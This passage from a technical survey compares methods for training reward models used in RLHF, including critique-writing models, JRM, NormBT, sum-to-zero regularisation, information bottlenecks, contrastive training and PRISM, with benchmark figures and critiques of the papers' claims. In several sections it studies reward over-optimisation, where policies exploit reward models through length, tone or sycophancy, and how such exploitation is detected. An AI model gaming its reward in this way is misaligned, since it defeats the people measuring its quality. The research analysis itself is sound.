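Training lasts two passes. In the first, the weight on the text loss, $\lambda$, is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. In the second, $\lambda$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1. Its average over both passes is about 0.78, far above GRM's 0.01. Accuracy was lower when $\lambda$ was held constant and when the model learned to score first.

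Yu and colleagues retrained an ordinary reward model and CLoud on the same preference pairs and backbone. These are the RewardBench results, in per cent.

| Model | One pass or one critique | Average over 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 86.4 | – |
| CLoud | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5 | 91.0 |

The paper reports that Critic-RM improves on the ordinary model by 3.7% to 4.7%, but those are relative figures. With a single critique, the gain is 3.2 or 4.1 points. Most of this gain comes from safety, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to over 94%. Accuracy on easy chat pairs fell slightly. CLoud gained only 1.2 points here, much less than in its original experiments, so the benefit of critiques depends a lot on the data and on how good the ordinary reward model already is.

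Critiques also made the scores less dependent on formatting. In RewardBench's maths pairs, people wrote most of the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, and final answers are formatted differently in the two sets. When Yu and colleagues gave both sets the same format, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%. The summarising version of Critic-RM lost 0.7 points and the ranking version lost 0.4.

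*Generative Verifiers*, by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), does without a reward head. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes the method as treating reward modelling as token prediction. The score is the probability of "Yes", as in the third kind of reward model that Razin and colleagues tested. Training adds a next-token loss on correct solutions to the loss on the verdict:

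$$L = -\log \pi(\text{verdict} \mid x, y) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{correct}} \mid x).$$

The $\lambda$ term is close to the one in Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, but here the language head also produces the score, so there is no randomly initialised layer to distort the backbone. A fuller version generates its reasoning before the verdict. Yu and colleagues note that the method is meant for checking maths and is hard to apply to subjective questions, which have no correct answer.

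Writing critiques takes a lot of compute. An ordinary reward model reads all the tokens of a response in parallel, but a model that writes critiques has to generate them one token at a time, so a 200-token critique adds about 200 sequential steps. Averaging over 32 critiques multiplies the number of tokens to generate by 32. In reinforcement learning, which may need scores for millions of responses, generating the critiques can take more compute than generating the responses. A generative verifier that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately avoids this extra compute but loses the written reasoning.

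Bad critiques can make a reward model less accurate. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) adds critiques from various language models to a reward model's input. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA backbone, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 54.5% to 75.0%. Critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model lowered it to 43.1%, and also lowered accuracy on safety and on hard chat pairs. They raised accuracy on ordinary chat from 20% to 57%, but that baseline is so far below chance that the reward model must have learned something badly wrong there. With a 35-billion-parameter backbone, the Llama 2 critiques did little harm.

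A model can also reach the right verdict through a bad critique, so accuracy alone doesn't measure critique quality. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares the claims in a critique with a checklist that GPT-5.5 writes from human feedback. The score is $2M/(a+h)$, where $a$ is the number of claims in the critique, $h$ is the number of checklist items and $M$ is the total of the matches between them. A critique with five claims, three of which fully match items on a four-item checklist, would score 0.67. The score is lower when a critique misses a point or is padded with claims that no person made.

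None of these experiments shows how learning to write critiques changes the hidden states. When CLoud or Critic-RM scores a response, the critique is part of the input, so any gain could come from the critique text rather than from the training. To isolate the effect of training, an experiment has to train a model on critiques and then have it score responses without writing one.

### Explanations used only in training

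Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, did this for image editing. An editing model changes an image according to an instruction such as "Replace the dog with a rabbit". The reward model takes the original image, the edited image and the instruction, and scores how well the edit follows the instruction and how good it looks. Their method, JRM, uses the language head only during training.

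JRM's backbone is Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images as well as text. The reward head takes the hidden state of a learned token at the end of the input. Because annotators can be inconsistent, JRM treats each score as a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the distributions of the two scores being compared. The language head learns to produce an explanation of the edit's quality. The total loss has the same form as GRM's, with $\alpha = 0.7$ and a ranking loss based on the averaged probability in place of the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

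GPT-5 wrote the explanations for 200,000 training samples. For each sample, it received the images, the instruction and the dataset's existing score from 1 to 4, and had to justify that score by naming the changed regions and describing any flaws in them. After training, JRM scores an edit in one pass without generating text.

#### Which text helped

Yang, Long and colleagues tested whether the content of the text mattered by varying the text while keeping the images, preference labels and architecture the same. They trained one reward model on captions that described the edit without judging it. They trained another on the original explanations, randomly shuffled onto the wrong samples, and a third on explanations that GPT-5 wrote without seeing the dataset's scores. The first two columns of figures give accuracy on two preference benchmarks, EditReward-Bench and MMRB2. The last two give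 the improvement in an image editor after reinforcement learning against each reward model.

| Text for the language head | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | RL gain, GEdit-Bench | RL gain, ImageEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ranking loss only) | 0.792 | 0.652 | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Captions | 0.823 | 0.671 | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Shuffled explanations | 0.683 | 0.592 | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Explanations written without the score | 0.840 | 0.682 | – | – |
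| Matched explanations (JRM) | 0.851 | 0.693 | +1.00 | +0.50 |

Matched explanations add 5.9 points on EditReward-Bench. Captions alone give about half of that gain, although they contain no judgement of quality, so learning to describe the images seems to help. Explanations written without the human score give about four-fifths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the score leaking into the text.

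GPT-5 supplies information that the ranking-only model never gets, so part of JRM's gain may be distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. But copying GPT-5's judgments can't explain all of the gain. GPT-5 scores 0.755 on EditReward-Bench when it judges edits itself, which is below the ranking-only model, yet explanations it wrote without seeing the scores raised the reward model to 0.840.

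The shuffled explanations lowered accuracy by 10.9 points. Yang, Long and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come from arbitrary text or from "random language regularization". The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because shuffled explanations make false claims about the images the model is given, and those claims could themselves lower accuracy. Neutral text on another subject would have been a better test of whether language modelling regularises the backbone, but the researchers did not try it.

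They also varied the weight:

| Benchmark | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward-Bench | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.847 |
| MMRB2 | 0.652 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.709 |

A weight of 0.3 on the auxiliary loss gives two-thirds of the gain on EditReward-Bench. Accuracy on that benchmark peaks at 0.7, while accuracy on MMRB2 peaks at 0.9, which leaves the ranking loss only a tenth of the weight. The smallest positive weight tested was 0.3, so the sweep doesn't show whether a weight as small as GRM's would have helped. The scores are averages over five inference seeds, which reduces evaluation noise but not the variation between training runs.

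With an older backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model scored 0.837 on EditReward-Bench, compared with 0.792 for EditReward, an earlier ranking model with the same backbone. The researchers took the EditReward score from the earlier paper instead of retraining that model, so other differences in training could have contributed to the difference in scores.

#### Effective rank

JRM is one of the few studies in this area to look at the hidden states themselves. Its main measure is effective rank, which estimates how many directions the hidden states really use. Put the hidden states for many inputs into a matrix, and let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be its singular values, which measure how strongly the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The standard definition is

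$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, though the ordinary rank is still 4.

*Joint Reward Modeling* reports an effective rank of 46.86 for the ranking-only model, 78.67 for the caption model and 91.77 for JRM. It gives no formula, but the figures for the ranking-only model and JRM match the exponential of their reported entropies. The caption model's reported entropy of 4.10 implies an effective rank of about 60, so either that entropy or the 78.67 is probably wrong. The caption model falls between the other two with either value.

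The low value for the ranking-only model fits the earlier account of the Bradley-Terry gradient, in which every pair pulls the hidden states along the same direction. But a higher effective rank isn't always better, since adding random noise to the hidden states would also raise it. The most useful comparison would be with the backbone before reward training. If its effective rank were already near 92, that would mean JRM preserved the features learned in pretraining, as the feature-distortion argument predicts, while a value near 47 would mean the explanations added to them. The paper doesn't report that figure, or one for the shuffled explanations.

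#### Reinforcement learning, and what the language head can still do

The team trained OmniGen2, an image editor, with Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for image generators. OmniGen2's score on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.42 to 7.24 with the ranking-only reward and to 7.42 with JRM. On ImageEdit-Bench, its score rose from 3.44 to 3.67 and 3.94, respectively.

Across three seeds, JRM gave average gains of 0.95 (standard deviation 0.06) on GEdit-Bench and 0.48 (0.04) on ImageEdit-Bench. The ranking-only method had only one run. If its results vary about as much, the difference between the two methods on ImageEdit-Bench is far too large to be chance. The difference on GEdit-Bench averages about 0.13, or two standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive given that single run. JRM also improved a stronger editor, by 0.12 and 0.08, but there was no ranking-only run for comparison.

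JRM doesn't use the language head for scoring, but it can produce feedback on request. The team selected poor edits, gave the editor JRM's comments and had it try again. Edits that had scored below 3 on an automatic quality measure improved by 2.39 on average, and those below 7 by 0.44. Some of this improvement is probably regression to the mean, since a second attempt at an unusually bad edit tends to be better even without comments. The experiment had no control group that tried again without comments.

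### Why GRM and JRM point in different directions

JRM and GRM have the same loss structure, but their results differ on two practical points. JRM does best with an $\alpha$ of 0.7 or 0.9, while GRM's default is 0.01 and its accuracy on unfamiliar data drops at 0.1. GRM benefited from predicting unrelated web pages and books, while shuffled explanations badly damaged JRM's performance. The tasks, backbones and data all differ, and no experiment has varied the possible causes separately, so the reasons suggested below are hypotheses.

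*Loss scaling* could explain part of the gap in $\alpha$. At face value, the ratio of text weight to ranking weight is about 230 times larger in JRM than in GRM. But if GRM's code sums over tokens, as its printed formula does, its text term for a 200-token response is equivalent to a weight of about 0.2 on the average log-probability per token. If JRM's code averages over tokens, as most training software does, its ratio is then only about 12 times larger. If both average, it is several thousand times larger. Scaling could therefore account for most, but not all, of the disagreement, or make it worse, depending on whether each codebase sums or averages.

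The content of the target text may explain the rest. Predicting a chosen response doesn't require the backbone to judge anything, so with a large weight on the text loss, GRM's backbone mainly learns to imitate good writing. Explaining an edit's flaws requires nearly the same information as scoring it, so extra weight on the text still trains the backbone for the task. Critic-RM fits this pattern because it also learns from evaluations and gives text most of the weight. JRM's results fit too, since captions helped less than explanations.

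Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) provide a loose parallel from chess in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*. They trained language models to choose the best move and added side tasks. Tasks about how moves change the board, such as predicting the next position, helped more reliably than tasks about the notation or counting pieces. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and positions drawn as text diagrams, adding 200,000 examples of the board-change tasks raised accuracy from 20.6% to 22.6%, while adding 200,000 more best-move examples raised it to 22.2%. The study involved no reward model, so it only makes the content hypothesis more plausible.

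*Contradictory supervision* would explain the different effects of unrelated text. Under this explanation, unrelated text is harmful only when it misdescribes the input. GRM's web pages and books came as separate passages. A language model predicts each passage from the passage's own earlier words, which doesn't conflict with the preference data. JRM's shuffled explanations were attached to images they didn't describe. The model could reduce that loss by ignoring the images and learning what explanations look like in general, or by memorising which wrong explanation went with which sample, which ten passes over the data gave it plenty of opportunity to do. Either solution would damage the scores, because the reward head depends on the backbone attending closely to the images.

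The weight on the auxiliary loss may also matter. GRM's unrelated text had little influence on the total loss, while JRM's shuffled explanations probably had the usual weight of 0.7. Training JRM on ordinary web text at 0.7 would separate the effect of irrelevant text from that of contradictory text, and training it on shuffled explanations at a much smaller weight would show how much of the damage comes from the weight alone. The matching experiment in GRM would attach each chosen response to the wrong prompt.

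## Regularisers that act directly on the hidden states

A text-generation loss constrains the hidden states through the language head and the text it predicts. Other methods work without the language head, by adding a penalty on the hidden states or the scores, or by reweighting the preference pairs. Most need only the preference pairs. These methods are based on different explanations of what goes wrong in ordinary training, and one of these explanations follows directly from the gradient on the reward head.

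### Distant pairs and the reward head

With $p$ again for the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice, the Bradley-Terry gradient on the reward head's weights has size

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right\rVert = (1-p)\,\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert.$$

The factor $1-p$ measures how wrong the model is. The other factor, the distance between the two responses' hidden states, does not depend on whether the model ranked them correctly.

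Suppose one pair has two long proofs that differ in a single bad step, and their hidden states are 2 apart. In another pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, and their hidden states are 20 apart. The reward model misranks the proofs ($p = 0.2$) and ranks the refusal pair correctly ($p = 0.9$). The gradient has size 1.6 for the proofs and 2.0 for the refusal pair, so the pair that the model already ranks correctly changes the head's weights more.

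The effect on each pair's own margin is even more uneven. A step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta(1-p)(h_c - h_r)$ to $w$, which raises the margin by $\eta(1-p)\lVert h_c - h_r\rVert^2$. At equal $p$, if one pair's hidden states are ten times as far apart as another's, its margin rises a hundred times as much.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, extend the argument to the backbone. Let $J_c$ and $J_r$ be the derivatives of the two hidden states with respect to the backbone's weights. The backbone's gradient is $-(1-p)(J_c - J_r)^\top w$. If close hidden states have similar derivatives, the norm of this gradient is at most a constant times $(1-p)\lVert h_c - h_r\rVert$. This upper bound doesn't show that distant pairs dominate the backbone's training. The measurements are more persuasive. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradient norms rose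 steadily with distance. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest average gradient.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$v = \frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the distance over recent batches and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The training code treats $v$ as a constant, so the model can't lower its loss by pushing hidden states apart to shrink $v$. With $\mu = 8$, the proofs get a weight of about 4 and the refusal pair 0.4. The gradients become 6.4 and 0.8, and the misranked pair now has eight times the influence.

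NormBT changes only how much each pair counts and doesn't constrain the hidden states. It doesn't fully equalise learning across pairs, because a pair's margin still grows at a rate proportional to the distance between its two hidden states. Dividing each pair's loss by the square of that distance would remove the dependence.

Xie and colleagues trained two backbones on 80,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Unified-Feedback and the curated Skywork collection. These are the RewardBench scores in per cent.

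| Backbone and data | Ordinary, average | NormBT, average | Ordinary, reasoning | NormBT, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Nearly all of the gain is in reasoning, as the theory predicts. In the last row, the model lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. Accuracy on hard chat pairs changed by less than 0.6 points in every setting, although those pairs also depend on subtle differences. The figures have no error bars, but the team searched over learning rates for the ordinary models, so the baseline isn't weak.

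In one ablation, ordinary gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update without rebalancing the pairs, raised reasoning accuracy for Gemma on Unified-Feedback from 75.4 to 78.0. That is about half of NormBT's gain, so some of the benefit may come from limiting a few very large updates. Another ablation removed NormBT's running average. The overall score fell to 67.8, well below ordinary training, because the scale of the whole loss then drifts with the scale of the hidden states.

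In a best-of-n test with up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, NormBT picked responses with higher gold scores than any baseline did. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback, which includes the proxies' training data. It may therefore make some of the same errors as the proxies.

### Centring the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, are also concerned with how far apart the hidden states get, but they focus on length. With a linear head and no bias term, the score factorises as

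$$r = \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the head and the hidden state. The head's length starts near 1 and hardly moved in training, across four models with four seeds each. A growing margin therefore has to come from the hidden states or from the angle. Hong and colleagues found that the distance between chosen and rejected hidden states grew throughout training and varied more and more from pair to pair. This fits the earlier account in which the hidden states shift to suit a nearly random head, though a vector can of course turn without changing length.

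From this they argue that excessive variation in the lengths of hidden states is the main source of over-optimisation. They use "over-optimisation" to mean accuracy that rises on familiar data and stalls or falls on unfamiliar data, which is closer to ordinary overfitting than to a falling gold score. The evidence for length is thin. In their plots for Qwen2.5 3B, the lengths run from about 174 to 186, a range of 7%. At a fixed angle, making a hidden state 7% longer makes its score 7% larger in magnitude and cannot change its sign, so most of the difference between scores must come from direction.

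Their remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). For a batch of $B$ pairs, it adds the square of the mean score:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\bar r^{\,2}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{i,c} + r_{i,r}\big).$$

BSR constrains the scores and affects the hidden states only through the reward head, along the direction of $w$. If a batch has scores of 3 and 1 for one pair and 2 and −2 for another, the mean is 1 and the penalty is $\lambda$. If the scores are 50, −50, 50 and −50, the penalty is zero, so BSR doesn't directly limit the margins.

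Differentiating the penalty gives a gradient of $(\bar r / B)\,w$ on the hidden state of every response in the batch, whatever the response's own score. Hong and colleagues state that this gradient is proportional to the response's own score, which would pull in outliers, but that doesn't follow from the loss.

There is a better way to see why BSR might reduce the spread. Let $a_i$ be the average of pair $i$'s two scores. For randomly drawn batches, the expected penalty is

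$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r^{\,2}\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[a]\big)^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{B}.$$

The squared mean fixes the overall offset of the scores. The variance term discourages the model from scoring both responses to one prompt very high and both responses to another very low. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain the offset or these differences between prompts. Larger batches weaken the variance term, so a developer who changes the batch size may need to change $\lambda$ too.

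The experiments used 51,200 training pairs and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. The test sets had unseen prompts, responses from unseen language models, or both. On these sets, reward models trained with BSR agreed better with the gold model, and their hidden states varied less in length. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone and the Skywork data, BSR improved accuracy by more than 5% on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences in content and style. Reinforcement learning against that reward model produced responses that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. This suggests that the policy relied less on length to raise its score.

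BSR's benefit on standard benchmarks doesn't seem to carry over reliably to other data and backbones. When Xie and colleagues added it to Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback, the RewardBench average was 72.23, against 72.25 without it, and reasoning accuracy dropped by a point. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops a reward model for images and text, tested a similar term that penalises the squared sum of the two scores. It tried weights up to 0.1 and left the term out of its default training. Neither study repeated Hong and colleagues' tests on unseen response models, so BSR may still help there.

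### The information bottleneck

GRM assumes that preference training destroys useful information in the hidden states. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from nearly the opposite concern, that the hidden states hold too much information. A reward head can use anything they encode, including features of the training responses that are unrelated to quality.

Their method inserts a narrow, noisy channel between the backbone and the score.

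1. An extra head on the backbone turns each response into a list of means $m_k$ and standard deviations $s_k$.
2. The training code draws a random value from each of these normal distributions. The values together form the latent representation.
3. A small network computes the score from the latent representation, and the two responses' scores give the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. A penalty pulls each distribution towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

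The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} \sum_k \tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_k^2 + s_k^2 - 1 - \log s_k^2\big),$$

where the inner sum is the KL divergence from the standard normal. A dimension that is always standard normal costs nothing but also carries no information, because its distribution is the same for every response. A dimension with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 costs about 2.3 before weighting. The model therefore gains from using a dimension only if the improvement in ranking outweighs the cost.

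This should filter out features that don't help to predict the labels. Shortcuts are harder to filter out because they do help. If labellers chose the longer response in 70% of the training pairs, length is informative about the labels, and the bottleneck can't use those pairs to detect that length won't be informative later. Miao and colleagues name length bias as a typical spurious feature, but their objective discourages only information whose penalty outweighs its benefit to prediction on the training data. The bottleneck could still reduce reliance on a weak shortcut, or stop the model from memorising individual responses.

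The evidence on over-optimisation is more direct than for most methods here. Miao and colleagues used the proxy and gold design. Their proxies had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the gold model was built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The gold model labelled responses to 20,000 instructions, and in one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate annotator disagreement. They then trained the policy with PPO.

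With the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising, and noisy labels made this considerably worse. With the bottleneck, both scores kept rising whether the labels were clean or noisy. The curves cover only the KL range that the team explored, so the gold score could still have peaked beyond it. A method that discourages memorisation should be robust to flipped labels, so the result is better evidence that the bottleneck reduces overfitting than that it filters out shortcuts.

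The latent representation may also help developers detect over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues noticed that when a policy over-optimised the reward, its responses became outliers in the latent space, far from those of the model before reinforcement learning. They found no such pattern in reward models without a bottleneck. They built an index of how far the new responses have separated from the old ones. A developer could use it to stop training early without a gold model.

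Follow-up work, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures the separation with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \bar s)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \bar s)},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the earlier responses' latent vectors. It counts distance in standard deviations. A shift of 6 counts as 3 in a direction where the earlier responses have a standard deviation of 2, and as 12 where they have one of 0.5. Responses that GPT-4 judged to be exploiting the reward model lay much further out than normal ones and formed a separate cluster. GPT-4's judgement stands in for the truth here, so an exploit that also fools GPT-4 could go uncounted.

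The bottleneck doesn't necessarily conflict with a text-generation loss, because the language head could keep the backbone's hidden states rich while the bottleneck limits what reaches the score. JRM's higher effective rank, for instance, is a property of the hidden states and doesn't show how much of them the score uses.

### Contrasting states within a response

The bottleneck selects information only by its value in ranking whole responses. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), from the data-labelling company Scale AI, Nath, Slack and colleagues train the hidden states along the response to carry a signal about where the response is heading.

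For each preference pair, the method samples two tokens $i < j$ from the chosen response. It also samples a token $m$ from the chosen response and a token $n$ from the rejected one. The added loss raises the cosine similarity of the hidden states in the first case and lowers it in the second:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\log \sigma\big(\cos(h^c_i, h^c_j)\big) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(\cos(h^c_m, h^r_n))\big), \qquad L = L_{\text{BT}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{con}}.$$

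The paper prints the contrastive loss without the minus signs needed to minimise it. With them included, the loss is 1.39 when all cosines are zero. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the loss can't fall below 0.63.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a similar loss trains a network to estimate a Q-function, the expected future reward of taking an action in a given state. Here the action is writing the next token, and the goal is a response that people prefer. At its optimum, an unrestricted version of this loss gives the log of the ratio between how often a later state follows on a good path and how often it appears as a bad example. The estimate can only be rough because a cosine can represent only log-ratios between −1 and 1, or ratios between about 0.37 and 2.7.

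The model could also lower the loss without learning anything about quality, by making each response's hidden states distinctive, since two states from the same response may be similar just because they share a topic or a style. A filtering experiment suggests that the model learns more than this. Nath and colleagues averaged the final hidden states of all the chosen solutions in a set of maths problems, then discarded any new solution with a token whose hidden state had a negative cosine with that average. On the MATH benchmark, this removed 66% of the sampled solutions and raised the share of correct ones from 40% to 52%. The accuracy of a majority vote over 50 samples rose from 55.6% to 59.6%. If the loss had taught the model only to tell responses apart, a single direction shared by all correct solutions wouldn't separate right from wrong on new problems. However, the experiment compared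 filtered voting with unfiltered voting, and filtering by an ordinary reward model's scores might have worked well too.

The reward scores improved as well. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on about 258,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one. AUROC rose by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two benchmarks that supplied the training problems, and by 0.04 on average on five others. The larger gains on familiar problems look more like better learning of the task, since a method that mainly protected pretrained features should help more on unfamiliar ones. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with Llama 3 8B as the backbone, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.5%.

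Accuracy measures the true quality of policies trained with PPO against the two maths reward models without needing a gold model, because a final answer is either right or wrong. The table shows each policy's accuracy in per cent, averaged over four runs.

| Benchmark | Before PPO | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, contrastive reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (in-distribution) | 75.9 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
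| MATH (in-distribution) | 43.6 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| algebra222 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 70.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 60.1 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| ASDiv | 77.7 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| MAWPS | 93.5 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| SVAMP | 79.6 | 78.5 | 81.2 |

Training against the ordinary reward model left the policy slightly worse than before on four of the seven benchmarks, while training against the contrastive one left it worse on none. This is consistent with less over-optimisation, but Nath and colleagues report only the results at the end of training. Without the proxy and true scores during training, we cannot tell whether the ordinary policy's true score rose and then fell, or whether the policy just learned less from a poorer reward.

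This contrastive loss could conflict with a text-generation loss. It pulls the hidden states of a chosen response towards one another, but a language head can only predict different next words from states that differ. The text-generation loss might usefully keep the states from collapsing together, or the two losses might cancel out.

*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also works on partial responses, but it links their scores and not their hidden states. It makes the scores of adjacent partial responses more alike when the next token was more probable, using the language model's probabilities as weights and not as a training target. This makes sense if the score of a partial response stands for the expected quality of the finished one. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the next token has probability $q$. Before that token, the expected quality is $q$ times the value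 with it plus $1-q$ times the average value of the alternatives, so adding it can change the value by at most $1-q$. A token with a probability of 0.95 can change the value by at most 0.05, whereas one with a probability of 0.1 might be a mistake that ruins the answer.

### Making scores independent of length and tone

A developer who already knows which shortcuts to worry about can penalise them explicitly. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) does this for several shortcuts at once. Its method, PRISM, first measures features $\Phi_j$ of every response. Length is the number of characters, and lexical diversity is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens. GPT-4o rates other attributes, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10.

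One part of the loss compares the two responses in a pair:

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Phi_j(y_c) - \Phi_j(y_r)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1,$$

where $\omega_j$ sets how quickly the similarity falls off. $K$ is 1 if the responses match on every feature and close to 0 if they differ a lot on all of them. PRISM subtracts $\lambda_1 K$ from the margin inside the Bradley-Terry loss, so matched pairs need a larger margin to reach the same loss. This makes sense, because if two responses have the same length and tone, neither can explain the labeller's choice.

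The effect is small at the values of $\lambda_1$ that Ye and colleagues used, which rose from 0.01 to 0.1 and then fell to 0.06. At 0.1, with a margin of 0.5, the gradient on the scores is only 6% larger for a fully matched pair than for a fully mismatched one. The model also learns the weights $\alpha_j$ during training. Because the loss rises with $K$, gradient descent shifts weight towards the features on which the responses differ most, which shrinks the term further.

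The other part of the loss acts on the scores of a whole batch. For each feature, it adds the square of the correlation between the feature and the score:

$$R = \sum_j \text{corr}(r, \Phi_j)^2, \qquad L = -\log\sigma\big(r_c - r_r - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 R.$$

If scores and length have a correlation of 0.4, length adds 0.16 to $R$. This term most directly serves the method's stated aim, though a score can depend nonlinearly on length and still have no linear correlation with it. If longer answers are better because they are more thorough, forcing the correlation with length to zero removes useful information. Ye and colleagues also include GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness among the features, which is odd, since a good reward model's scores should correlate with helpfulness.

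The motivation for PRISM comes from the theory of group-invariant kernels, which treats a change of length or tone as a transformation that should leave the reward unchanged. The loss adjusts margins and penalises correlations with features the developer has measured, but it doesn't enforce that invariance.

On RM-Bench, an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with any of the three. Policies tuned with PRISM's scores had higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than those tuned with an ordinary reward model, and their responses did not become unusually long.

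Training on paraphrases can make a reward model more invariant without a list of features it should ignore. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that small rewordings that keep the meaning can push the accuracy of strong reward models below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the accuracy lost to rewording on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, and also helped with kinds of rewording that weren't in the training.

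In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that those involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases, such as a preference for the style of particular language models. A method that needs a list of shortcuts can't help with these new biases until someone notices them.

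### Comparisons with GRM

PRISM is the only method here that has been compared directly with GRM. On RewardBench, with Llama 3 8B as the backbone, PRISM scored 87.8 and GRM scored 87.0. PRISM's largest lead was in safety (91.1 against 89.4). The overall lead of 0.8 points is small and has no error bars, and PRISM had the advantage of using GPT-4o's ratings.

On RM-Bench the gap looks bigger, with PRISM at 71.0 and the best GRM at 68.2. But PRISM used the newer Llama 3.1 there and GRM used Llama 3, and their training data differed. Another reward model in the same comparison, URM, scored 67.2 with Llama 3 and 70.0 with Llama 3.1, a difference of 2.8 points, the same as the gap between PRISM and GRM. GRM beat PRISM by 48.6 to 46.9 on the benchmark's hard pairs, where resistance to shortcuts should matter most because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

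Xie and colleagues ran no GRM model, but their results can be roughly compared with GRM's main experiments, which used the same small backbone and data source. On RewardBench, their ordinary Gemma 2B model, trained on 80,000 pairs, scored about four points higher than Yang and colleagues' ordinary Gemma 2B model, trained on 400,000. That difference is larger than GRM's gain over its own baseline and about three times NormBT's gain. Xie and colleagues' search over learning rates may account for part of it. Gains over a baseline can't be ranked across papers when the baselines differ this much.

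The objectives in the table below all omit a text-generation loss, so it remains unknown whether their gains would add to GRM's.

| Method | What it constrains | Extra data or models | Combined with a text-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training (Nath and colleagues) | Similarity of hidden states within a chosen response and between chosen and rejected ones | None | No |
| Information bottleneck (Miao and colleagues) | How much information reaches the score | Two small extra networks on the backbone | No |
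| Sum-to-zero regularisation (Hong and colleagues) | The mean score of a batch | None | No |
| NormBT (Xie and colleagues) | Each pair's weight in the loss | None, only a running average | No, but tested with margins and label smoothing |
| PRISM (Ye and colleagues) | Correlation between scores and chosen features | Measured features, including GPT-4o's ratings | No |

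## Effects on preference accuracy

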